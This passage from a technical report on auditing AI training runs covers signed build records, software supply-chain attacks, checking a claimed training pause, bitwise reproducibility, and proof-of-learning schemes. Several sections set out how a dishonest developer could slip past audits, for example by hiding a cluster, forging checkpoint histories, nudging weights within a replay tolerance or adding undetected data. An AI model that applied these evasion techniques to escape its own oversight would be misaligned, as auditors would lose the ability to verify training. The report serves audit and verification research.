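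One solution is to close the record at every restart or change and open a new one. A run with 30 interventions would have 31 records, and each segment of training after the first would start from a checkpoint listed in an earlier record. A program could check this quickly. If a segment started from a checkpoint that appeared in none of the earlier records, the auditor would know that something had gone unrecorded.

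Records that cover a long period are much less useful. The in-toto software includes a tool for steps that people carry out partly by hand, which records the files at the start and end of the step. A developer could use it once for a six-week training run and get a correctly signed record that contains nothing about what happened in between.

The developer should also keep records of abandoned work, such as the discarded runs from Olmo 3's later stages. If it records only the steps that led to the released model, an auditor can't tell how many versions the team tried or whether it dropped a safer one.

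Reinforcement learning fits the format worst. Pretraining text exists before the run begins, so the developer can hash it then, but a reinforcement-learning run produces its own training data as it goes, with graders on other machines. SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, even at Level 3, so a developer could meet that level without naming the graders. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level, under which a build had to fix its inputs in advance, list them all and use no others. That level also required reproducible builds, which ordinary training can't provide, but an auditor should at least apply its rules on inputs to data sets and graders.

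### The software underneath

Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure how much software an AI system depends on. They listed the functions this software performs, from collecting data to monitoring a live service, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, showed that somebody used it in production, and they made sure every function had at least one project.

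The resulting 48 projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those depend on, the total is 11,508. Together with the 48 projects, they contain about 392 million lines of code. Packages that nobody chose directly contain nearly four lines for each line in the chosen projects.

These numbers are for a plausible collection of software, not any company's actual one. They cover data collection and serving as well as training, so a training run would use only part of the software counted. They also leave out developers' private code and, for projects written in C and C++, include only direct dependencies.

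Auditors can't read that much code, but they can check that the same code ran from start to finish. The record for each segment of the run should include the container's hash, because the name alone doesn't identify the version. Developers often start from ready-made containers such as NVIDIA's, and when NVIDIA patches one, the environment changes for every job that inherits from it. A run that restarts in its third week could pick up the patched version under the old name.

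### Malicious packages with valid records

Cesarano and Monperrus may have misclassified the LiteLLM attack as a case of valid signatures on malicious code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says initial evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed the company's build pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Two malicious versions of the library appeared there on 24 March 2026 and stayed for about 40 minutes until PyPI quarantined them. They contained code to send stolen credentials to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its build pipeline.

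If that is right, build records could have stopped the attack. The malicious packages would have had no record from the official pipeline, so users who required one would have rejected them. LiteLLM's official container was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

According to *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's team checked the last 20 versions after the attack and found no signs of compromise, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the result. The company also compared published packages with the matching Git commits. A model developer cannot make the same comparison, because a checkpoint looks nothing like the code that produced it.

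In May 2026, attackers used the build system of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, to publish 84 malicious packages under its name. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that TanStack's release job loaded the attackers' code from a poisoned cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. The code searched the job's memory for the token that proved the job's identity, then used it to publish the packages and get their attestations signed. The signatures were valid, and the attestations named the correct repository and workflow.

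Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that the attestations were valid at Build Level 3. That level is supposed to keep signing secrets away from the steps that users control. So either TanStack's release job didn't meet Level 3, or that requirement doesn't cover a token that can be exchanged for a signature.

A training cluster can have the same weaknesses. Jobs may share a cache of tokenized text, and if one job can write to a cache that another reads, the hash of the original text doesn't verify the data the second job trains on. Training jobs also run researchers' code, so they shouldn't hold credentials for signing checkpoints. A separate service could read the finished files and sign their hashes.

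### Deciding what to trust

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto only shift what an outsider must trust when verifying a model, from the file itself to whoever signed the record. An attacker who controls the training cluster, or the system that signs for it, can produce a valid record for a poisoned model, much as TanStack's attackers did for their packages.

They are right, but moving trust can still help. SLSA relies on experts inspecting a few build platforms very carefully so that computers can then check any number of files from those platforms. That inspection is more worthwhile for a platform that builds thousands of packages than for a cluster that produces a handful of released models a year. It also matters who signs the records. If a developer rents its cluster, the cloud company could sign a record of the machines, the times and the container's hash, and a dishonest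 developer would then need the cloud company's help to falsify it. Chips that attest to their own software could reduce the need to trust either company, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that this doesn't yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

The auditor can also reduce the number of steps that need trust by splitting the pipeline, as Cesarano and Monperrus propose, and relying on attestation only for training. They would check other steps, such as quantizing the weights, by hash.

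Merging checkpoints should usually be checkable too, since it is mostly averaging. An auditor with the two midtraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 could redo the merge and compare the result. Collecting web pages can't be checked this way, because the web has changed since. Filtering pages with a fixed rule, such as dropping those under 200 words, will give the same result every time, but a model that scores pages for quality might give slightly different scores on different machines.

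Auditors should repeat the data steps in full where they can. If somebody has corrupted ten of 100,000 training text files, an auditor who reprocesses a random 1% of the files has only about a 10% chance of picking any of the ten. Reprocessing everything is a big job, but it takes far less computation than training.

The auditor still has to rely on attestation for the training run itself, where the model learns nearly everything it can do. Checking the other steps separately is worthwhile mainly because it narrows the search. If the data, the starting checkpoint and the conversions all match, tampering with those steps is unlikely, and the auditor can concentrate on who had access to the run while it was in progress.

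### Checking a claimed pause

Build records can also help test claims about an unfinished run. In August 2026, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. An auditor with access to the company's clusters could check such a claim against scheduler, power-supply and storage records.

The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, should show that the run stopped or never started. This proves little by itself, because the company could have started the same job under another name, so the auditor should account for how all the processors were used. Suppose a cluster has 20,000 processors and the hold lasts 14 days, which makes 6.72 million processor-hours. The log shows 4.1 million processor-hours of serving customers, 0.9 million of evaluations and 1.5 million of idle time. That leaves 220,000 unexplained, enough to keep about 650 processors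 busy for the two weeks.

Power readings come from separate equipment, and sometimes from an electricity company, so they are harder for a developer to forge. They would expose a cluster that was supposedly idle but drew full power. They would be much less useful for identifying what work a busy cluster was doing. For example, much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, which can draw power in much the same way as answering customers.

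Storage records are more specific, because a run in progress saves checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint with the optimizer's state can take up more than 10 terabytes, so the auditor would look for new files of about that size. The developer could also give an outsider a hash of the latest checkpoint when the hold began, to record where the run should resume. If the run hadn't started yet, the hash would be of the checkpoint it was due to start from.

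A dishonest developer could leave a cluster out of the records it gives the auditor and continue the run there. The records the auditor saw would all be genuine. The developer could also pause the "largest" run and start three smaller ones on the same tasks. It could keep generating and grading attempts for later use, and because this changes no weights, its claim that training had stopped would be literally true. It could also secretly train a copy to find out which settings work best, then use them when it resumes from the lodged checkpoint.

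To guard against this, the auditor should agree with the company on what counts as the run before looking at any logs, and check the company's list of clusters against its cloud invoices and electricity bills. The auditor would need to ask more about the 650 unexplained processors, but they are only about 3% of the cluster, and broken machines or mislabelled jobs could account for them.

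## Why training runs do not repeat bit for bit, and what it costs to make them

An auditor can't confirm a model's weights by repeating the training run and comparing hashes, mostly because of how computers round numbers. Engineers can make a run repeat exactly, but this slows training by anywhere from less than 1% to a factor of twelve, depending mainly on whether the repeat has to match on one type of hardware or on any.

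### Rounding and the order of addition

Most of the arithmetic in training uses floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so computers round the result of nearly every operation. This rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Numbers of this size are 8 apart in the format, so in the second calculation the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000 before the last addition.

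Developers often use bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, because it is faster. If a program adds 1,024 ones in bf16, one at a time, the total stops at 256 because the format can't hold 257 and rounds it down. Adding the ones in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives the correct 1,024. Training software usually keeps running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

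A training run consists largely of long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides each one among many units working at once. In one common, fast method, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition therefore depends on tiny differences in timing and can change between runs, even on the same machine.

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the text. The researchers calculated the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. The deviation fell to zero when the units had to add their parts in a fixed order.

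Some software also tries several methods for an operation and keeps the fastest. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists this among the causes of non-repeating results, since a different choice can change the order in which numbers are added.

### Differences between machines

Other causes matter only when the hardware or the number of machines changes. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) had to find all of these causes because their company, Gensyn, wanted to train a model so that anyone could repeat every training step exactly on quite different hardware.

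Many processors can calculate a × b + c either with one "fused" instruction that rounds once or with two instructions that each round. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if the processor rounds only at the end, but 0.01 if it first rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61. The method used depends on the compiler and the processor. Division can also give different results, because an ordinary processor (CPU) divides directly, while NVIDIA's software may multiply by a reciprocal that it has already rounded.

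Subnormal numbers are extremely close to zero, below about 10⁻³⁸ in 32-bit floating point. They are slow to compute with, so some hardware treats them as zero. Apple's GPUs do this, but CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep subnormal numbers by default.

Training also needs random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, is supposed to make the sequence repeatable. But a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the random number used in a given place depends on how the software divided the work.

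With an ordinary data loader, the order of the training text depends on how many processors share it. A run that moves from 512 to 1,024 processors partway through, as Olmo 3's did, could therefore train on the remaining text in a different order than if it had stayed on 512.

The processors must also add their gradients together. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, adds them in an order that depends on the number of processors and the connections between them. When Gensyn redid one of NCCL's sums on a single device, the results agreed to about one part in a hundred billion. That is more than accurate enough for training, but the hashes still differ.

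### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time it runs on the same machine in the same software environment. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives exactly the same bits on different machines. Most training frameworks offer a deterministic mode. In PyTorch, a widely used framework, this mode uses deterministic methods where they exist and stops with an error at operations known to have none, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

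A computation that repeats exactly on one GPU often gives different results on another. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares the answers of one small language model on two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation, with the same software and identical requests. The wording differed in about 58% of the answers, although accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that across three less similar GPUs, a model's answers differed on most problems, and on 89% of the school maths problems in one test. Both experiments used models that were already trained. In training, the differences would also accumulate, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous step.

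Determinism may be enough for an audit if the auditor can get the same type of GPU and the same software. But frontier developers use hardware that few outsiders can match, so the auditor might have to borrow the developer's own machines, which a dishonest developer could tamper with. With a bitwise reproducible run, the auditor could choose a machine the developer has never touched.

### How far repeated runs drift apart

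Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much these small differences matter by the end of training. They retrained a released billion-weight model twice on their own GPUs, with the original code and starting weights, and the same 100 billion tokens of data in the same order. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed.

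By the end of training, the weights bore little resemblance to the original's. The cosine similarity between the two sets, which would be 1 if they were in the same proportions and close to 0 if they were unrelated, was only 0.11. For runs that had used different seeds, it was 0.0004. Some of the remaining resemblance probably comes from starting from the same weights.

The models' behavior also differed. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety training, then recorded how often it refused each of about 3,200 requests written to get around that training. Refusal rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run, and 0.811 between models from separate runs with the same data but different seeds. Reusing the original seed and starting weights barely raised the correlation above 0.811. Changing the data as well as the seed lowered it only from 0.811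 to 0.779.

*Reproducible by Seed?* cites an earlier experiment by Summers and Dinneen, which found that changing one bit of a model's starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

Average test scores are much steadier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three models trained with different seeds. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a model finished the last tenth of their training on entirely different text and averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Their scores on one test of common sense varied more, from 63.1 to 64.8. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) likewise found in *PolyPythias* that 50 pretraining runs of small models mostly developed in the same way, though a few were outliers.

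Some runs fail by chance. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their seed became unstable and did not recover. The researchers had deliberately added noise to the training data, and none of their runs on clean data failed this way. Fine-tuning results can also vary widely with the seed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on one task had a variance of 18.2 across five seeds, a standard deviation of more than four percentage points.

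An auditor who retrains a model from the developer's recipe and gets an average of 54.0 instead of 54.3 has therefore learned very little. That difference would often appear even if the recipe were accurate. It could also appear if the developer had hidden a few poisoned documents, because documents that plant a secret trigger needn't affect the average. Since runs vary, a safety test applies to the weights the developer tested, not to the recipe. A company that loses the approved files and trains a replacement in exactly the same way needs to repeat the tests.

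### Reinforcement learning and live tools

Reinforcement learning can magnify a rounding difference, because the model's attempts become its training data. The model writes them one token at a time, so a difference that changes one token can change all the tokens after it. The model then learns from a different attempt, possibly with a different score.

The software that generates the attempts also processes requests in batches. *The Token Not Taken* summarizes work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation in models' answers to this batching. GPU routines can be deterministic for inputs of a given size, but the size of a batch depends on how many other requests have arrived, and a different size can change the order in which numbers are added. "Batch-invariant" routines prevent this by processing each request the same way whatever else is in the batch.

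Many developers also run reinforcement learning asynchronously, to avoid leaving GPUs idle. Some GPUs generate attempts while others update the weights, so an attempt may come from a version of the model that is several updates old. Suppose the software starts each update as soon as it has 512 finished attempts. If a slow network connection makes one attempt finish 513th instead of 512th, the update uses a different set of attempts, even if every calculation is deterministic.

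Live tools can also make runs differ for reasons outside the developer's control. If a model searches the web during training, the same search may give different results a week later. If a test has a ten-second limit, a program the model wrote might pass in 9.9 seconds on a quiet machine but take 10.1 seconds on a busy one and fail, so the model would get opposite rewards for the same code.

A developer can deal with most of this by recording it. The record would need to include every attempt, tool result and score, the version of the weights that produced each attempt, and the order in which training used them. An auditor with deterministic software could then repeat the weight updates as if the attempts were ordinary training data. To check that the recorded weights produced the attempts, the auditor would have to regenerate a sample of them with batch-invariant software and the same random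 numbers. The auditor would have to rely on the record for replies from live websites.

### How Open-1B became reproducible

Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in six machines of eight. Because the training was bitwise reproducible, anyone can repeat a single step on one ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record.

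Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library that gives identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It also wrote its own software for the data and the communication between GPUs, and set a rule for each cause of differences in results.

| Cause | When it can change the weights | Open-1B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition within a GPU | On any repeat, even on the same machine | Use one order on all hardware |
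| Fused multiply-add | When the processor or compiler changes | Always round twice |
| Division in averages | When a GPU replaces a CPU | Always multiply by a reciprocal calculated in advance |
| Subnormal numbers | When the type of processor changes | Always treat them as zero |
| Random numbers | When the processor or the division of work changes | Calculate each one from the seed and its position |
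| Data order | When the number of GPUs changes | Use one fixed sequence of text |
| Addition between GPUs | When the number or layout of GPUs changes | Use a fixed order that one device can repeat |

Several of these rules make every machine behave like the least capable one. For example, NVIDIA's GPUs can handle subnormal numbers but Apple's discard them, so Donaghy and colleagues made all the hardware discard them.

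An ordinary random-number generator produces its sequence in order, and each GPU may be at a different point in it. Open-1B uses a counter-based generator, which can calculate the thousandth number directly from the seed and the number 1,000, so the result is the same no matter which GPU computes it or when.

The data software similarly uses the seed to choose which source supplies the next document and to shuffle the documents within each source. It then joins the documents and cuts the text into windows of 4,097 tokens. The sequence of windows depends only on the seed and the data, and the software assigns them to GPUs afterwards. With 48 GPUs, numbered from zero, window 50 goes to GPU 2, and with 32 GPUs it goes to GPU 18, but each step still uses the same windows.

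The shuffling depends partly on a hash of each source's name. Gensyn used the standard hash function SHA-256 because Python's built-in one gives different results for the same name each time the program restarts, which would stop the shuffling from repeating.

GPUs also have to add their gradients in a fixed order, which requires deterministic "collectives", the operations that combine data from many processors. Within each machine, every GPU collects its assigned part of the gradients from the other GPUs and adds the contributions in numerical order. The software then adds the six machines' totals in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6), combines the first two results and finally adds the third. A single computer can repeat these additions one after another in the same grouping.

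Open-1B also does much of its multiplication with 8-bit whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so their order doesn't matter and the GPU can use its fast circuits for this type of arithmetic. (Gensyn handled one difficult sum in attention in a similar way, by converting the numbers to a 64-bit format with a fixed number of decimal places, in binary.)

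The run gave Gensyn a practical test of its method. Engineering problems split the training into seven segments, and each restart from an earlier checkpoint repeated some steps. The company checked the restarts by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes.

### What Open-1B's method cost

Gensyn compared its software with a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model. These are the speeds without hashing, in tokens per second.

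| Software | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stock PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |
| Reproducible, bf16 | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) |

The gap narrowed mainly because the PyTorch version lost efficiency on a slow network. The reproducible version spends so much longer calculating that communication delays affect it proportionally less. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the overhead of reproducibility falls with scale. On the fast networks of a frontier cluster, the factor might well stay closer to 6.8.

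Gensyn also hashed the weights, gradients, optimizer state and data at every step, which took about six seconds. Donaghy and colleagues call this a cost of auditing, since the run would be reproducible without it. Over 80,957 steps, however, it adds up to about five and a half days. With hashing included, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times fewer than PyTorch without it. At PyTorch's speed the training would have taken about four days, compared with the 27.8 days that Gensyn's GPUs actually spent training. (The rest of the 29.5 days went on failures and other engineering problems.)

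Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic because reproducible bf16 was too slow, but in early attempts parts of the model became unstable and the engineers had to change the method. At the end of training, Open-1B's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 0.2 higher than the bf16 version's, on a total of about 2.6. The slowdown also limited the amount of training. Open-1B was trained on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2's similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, and averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 averaged 31.9.

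The experiment covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where asynchronous updates and live tools would make runs even harder to repeat. All of its authors work for Gensyn, which sells related technology, so the results need independent confirmation. The reported overhead is probably not skewed in the company's favor, because it chose a fast baseline and published a large slowdown.

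Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as "proprietary". That matters for an audit because a mistake in the library would produce the same wrong answer on every machine, so the hashes would still match. Another team could guard against this by writing its own version from the published rules.

### Determinism on one type of GPU

A developer that only needs repeatable results on its own hardware can let each GPU use its usual instructions, as long as the order of operations stays fixed. The developer needs deterministic "kernels", the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU.

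Most kernels lose little speed in typical training when made deterministic, according to Qiang and colleagues. The exception is the gradient calculation in attention, where many units contribute to the same total. FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has a deterministic mode that makes the units add their parts in turn. Units that finish early have to wait, which can reduce the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%.

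A 37.9% drop in speed makes the calculation take 61% longer, but if it normally takes up a tenth of the training time, the whole run takes only about 6% longer.

Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by reordering the work so that units tend to finish when it is their turn to add their results. Their kernels were up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, but slightly slower with one type of attention on the longest texts. For a full model layer, the average gain was about 5%. Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and they report that this matches their experience training on thousands of GPUs.

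*FoldAttention* (2026) describes a method that avoids the waiting by using a form of addition that gives the same result in any order. It reports that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor take 24% and 19% longer than the normal modes. With FoldAttention, the time for a complete training step of a model with a billion weights was within 0.5% of normal. Three training runs of 2,000 steps each ended with identical weights. These results are encouraging, but each run covered only about 33 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Open-1B's training.

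The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used such methods on a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that are both deterministic and batch-invariant, for use in pretraining, post-training and serving. In one attention kernel, each unit of the GPU adds to its own total, and the software then combines the totals in a fixed order. The report calls the overhead "minimal" but gives no figure.

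DeepSeek did this mainly to make its own debugging easier. If the loss suddenly jumps during a deterministic run, engineers can repeat the same steps and look for the cause, whereas in an ordinary run the jump might not happen again. Qiang and colleagues say that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry for similar reasons. An auditor might therefore find that a developer already trains deterministically.

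Deterministic kernels don't guarantee a deterministic run. DeepSeek's software also uses stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random, when it sends some gradients between GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues warn that stochastic rounding prevents exact repetition across machines unless the random numbers come from a counter-based generator. An auditor repeating such a run would need to know how the developer generated the random numbers.

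### Costs at frontier scale

The slowdown from determinism is easiest to predict on one type of GPU. Published measurements suggest it is a few percent or less for pretraining, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that the method works for large models. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 45 days, so a 1% slowdown would have added less than half a day. With Open-1B's six-machine slowdown factor of 5.2, it would have taken about 230 days or needed roughly five times as many GPUs.

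Hashing needn't be a serious obstacle either. It took Gensyn a nearly constant six seconds regardless of the number of machines, because each GPU's share of the work stayed the same. The company copied the data to the CPU before hashing it, and expects to remove nearly all of the delay by hashing on the GPU instead. A developer could also hash only every hundredth step, which would add about 0.2% on average to Open-1B's usual step time of 28 seconds, but a mismatch would then locate the problem only to within a hundred steps.

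Communication might slow training down more. Gensyn's fixed-order addition between machines took 13% longer than NCCL's with two machines, but 3.5 times as long with six. Each machine sends all its gradients in every round of pairing, and 1,024 machines would need ten rounds. This slowdown may be avoidable. DeepSeek exchanges gradients in pieces, and each GPU adds up the pieces it receives, much as Gensyn's GPUs do within a single machine. DeepSeek chose this method for accuracy, but it could also be deterministic if every GPU added its pieces in a fixed order.

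Nobody has published the overhead of bitwise reproducibility across different hardware for a frontier model. Better kernels might reduce Open-1B's overhead factor of five to twelve, but frontier developers use specialized circuits and low-precision formats that vary between chips, and making them all round the same way could sacrifice much of their speed. Nobody has published a figure for a large asynchronous reinforcement-learning run either, where the largest overhead might be storing the attempts and tool results.

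If a run is deterministic only on one type of GPU, repeating it years later requires old hardware and software that still work, a cost that speed tests don't measure. A run from 2026 may be impossible to repeat in 2031 if the developer has sold the GPUs or can no longer install the old drivers. To keep the run checkable, the developer would have to keep a few working machines of the same type, with the exact software, for as long as an auditor might need them.

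## Checking a run by repeating parts of it

An auditor who can't repeat a whole training run may still be able to repeat short pieces of it. In a replay, the auditor loads one of the developer's saved checkpoints, trains on the recorded data up to the step of the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the developer's. Rounding differences then build up over perhaps a hundred steps instead of tens of thousands.

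*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) was an early proposal for such partial checks. The verifier recomputes the steps between chosen checkpoints and tests whether the results match recorded hashes. Ordinary training doesn't reproduce exactly, so even an honest developer would fail that test. Later researchers have either accepted results that are close enough or found ways to make the recomputed results match exactly.

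### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) accepts a repeated result if it is close to the original. Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with stolen models. A thief who copies a model's final weights doesn't have its training history, and they hoped that inventing a convincing one would take at least as much work as training the model.

During training, the developer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples each step used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

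The verifier begins with the starting weights. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test can check whether they look random. If they came from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own, since otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim the stolen weights were a lucky initialization. Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, repeats the few segments where they moved most. A segment passes if the repeated weights are within a tolerance, δ, of the saved ones. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest training mostly changes the weights gradually, while a forged history probably contains a jump.

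The tolerance must be larger than the differences between honest repeats, but well below the distance between two independently trained models. In tests on two small image classifiers, short segments left plenty of room between these limits. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between independent models, while repeating all 78,000 steps of the smaller classifier's training gave an error of about 96% of that distance. Saving checkpoints more often therefore allows a stricter tolerance, but requires proportionally more storage.

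### Forgeries within the tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a forgery that another team had proposed. The forger picks a false starting point, draws a straight line from it to the stolen weights, and places checkpoints along the line, each much closer than δ to the next. The forger also adjusts the training examples so that training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up within δ of the next checkpoint and the segment passes.

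Fang and colleagues, who include all seven researchers behind the original proposal, found that this forgery works only with a generous tolerance and widely spaced checkpoints, both of which the verifier should control. But they also built forgeries that worked under many settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did. One weakness was that the verifier checks the largest moves, so a forger who knows this can steer it towards segments that will pass. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

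An auditor faces a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as successful only if it costs less than training, but a developer that wants to hide a data set has already paid for training and may be willing to pay again for a false training record.

Any tolerance leaves room for a deliberate change. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces all the differences between two sets of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance. A dishonest developer can choose among them deliberately, rather than getting one by chance from hardware noise.

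These choices can add up over a run. Suppose a run has 800 segments, and in each one the developer pushes the weights just under δ in the same direction. If training neither corrects nor amplifies the pushes, they total almost 800δ. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and total about 28δ, because their total grows with the square root of the number of segments. Replays won't reveal the accumulated push, because each one starts from the developer's checkpoint, which already contains the earlier pushes.

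### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) more directly address the auditor's question of whether the declared data produced these weights. They assume a developer that may spend more on deception than it spent on training.

Their method makes the random seed depend on the data. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a random number *r* of its choice, and hashes the result:

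*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₐ*), *r*)

The seed *s* fixes the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later deletes one comma from the data, the seed changes, and the new order does not match the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to work backwards from finished weights to a harmless data set that would explain them.

The verifier then looks for signs that the model trained on the documents in that order. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's loss on a document from its average loss on text held out of training. If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on the document is 3.0, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the document's turn, then slowly fade. An invented checkpoint won't show the jump. Testing 1% of the documents in every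 segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and the verifier can reserve full replays for segments that look suspicious.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps. They joined the first half of one run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorized the earlier data. Checkpoints whose weights lay along a straight line also failed the test, because they had memorized nothing. The test even detected when a segment had skipped a small share of its declared documents.

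Extra documents are a bigger problem, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. When the researchers added 50% more data to a segment, or 5% more from a different source, the weights moved unusually far and a replay exposed the addition. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where most of the training data doesn't exist when the developer fixes the seed.

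Newer schemes fix the way the verifier chooses segments. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer combines the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints (an epoch is one pass through the data) into a Merkle tree, which reduces many hashes to a single "root", and publishes the root. After that, a random draw decides which segments to check, using a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer can't steer the draw or alter the chosen checkpoints afterwards.

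*SciCheck* also lets the trainer delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn. This saves a lot of space, but an auditor who becomes suspicious a year later can't check them. Pretraining often goes through the data only about once, so a developer would also need to hold draws much more often than once an epoch. *OVIG* (2026) similarly replays training between committed states, and the distance between those states can be adjusted to balance detail against the storage needed for evidence. *SciCheck* still accepts results that are close but not identical, so a small enough change would pass the check.

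### Recording rounding decisions

An exact check requires the repeated part to match the original run, with no tolerance for small numerical differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to get identical results from different GPUs by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions.

Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation, for example from 64 bits to 32. Results from different GPUs first differ in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the differences, except when a number is close to a rounding boundary. If the parties round to whole numbers, a result of 2.4999 on the trainer's GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the auditor's becomes 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor uses that record to round down too, which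 also gives 2.

The auditor mustn't copy every rounding decision the trainer made. Suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999. Both would normally round to 2, but the trainer rounds down to get there, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 1. The trainer therefore records its direction only for numbers near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Auditors should also confirm that their own result was near the boundary each time they follow the record, since a dishonest trainer might otherwise use it to push numbers the wrong way.

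With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. They estimate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage if it compared the weights at every step, and would still leave some chance of error. Nobody has shown that their method works for a model thousands of times larger. Frontier developers may also be reluctant to slow training down by calculating with extra digits.

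### Settling a disagreement

If an exact replay fails, the developer may say that the auditor's computer made the mistake. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Gensyn, offer a way to settle this without asking a third party to repeat the training. Their method relies on an early version of RepOps, the library behind Open-1B. Honest parties using RepOps always get identical results, so a disagreement means that at least one party is wrong.

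Suppose two parties each trained a model for 80,000 steps and got different weights. Each sends a referee the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The hashes agree at step 28,000 and differ at step 32,000, so the parties repeat those 4,000 steps and send 20 more hashes. This narrows the disagreement to 200 steps, and further rounds narrow it to ten steps and then to one.

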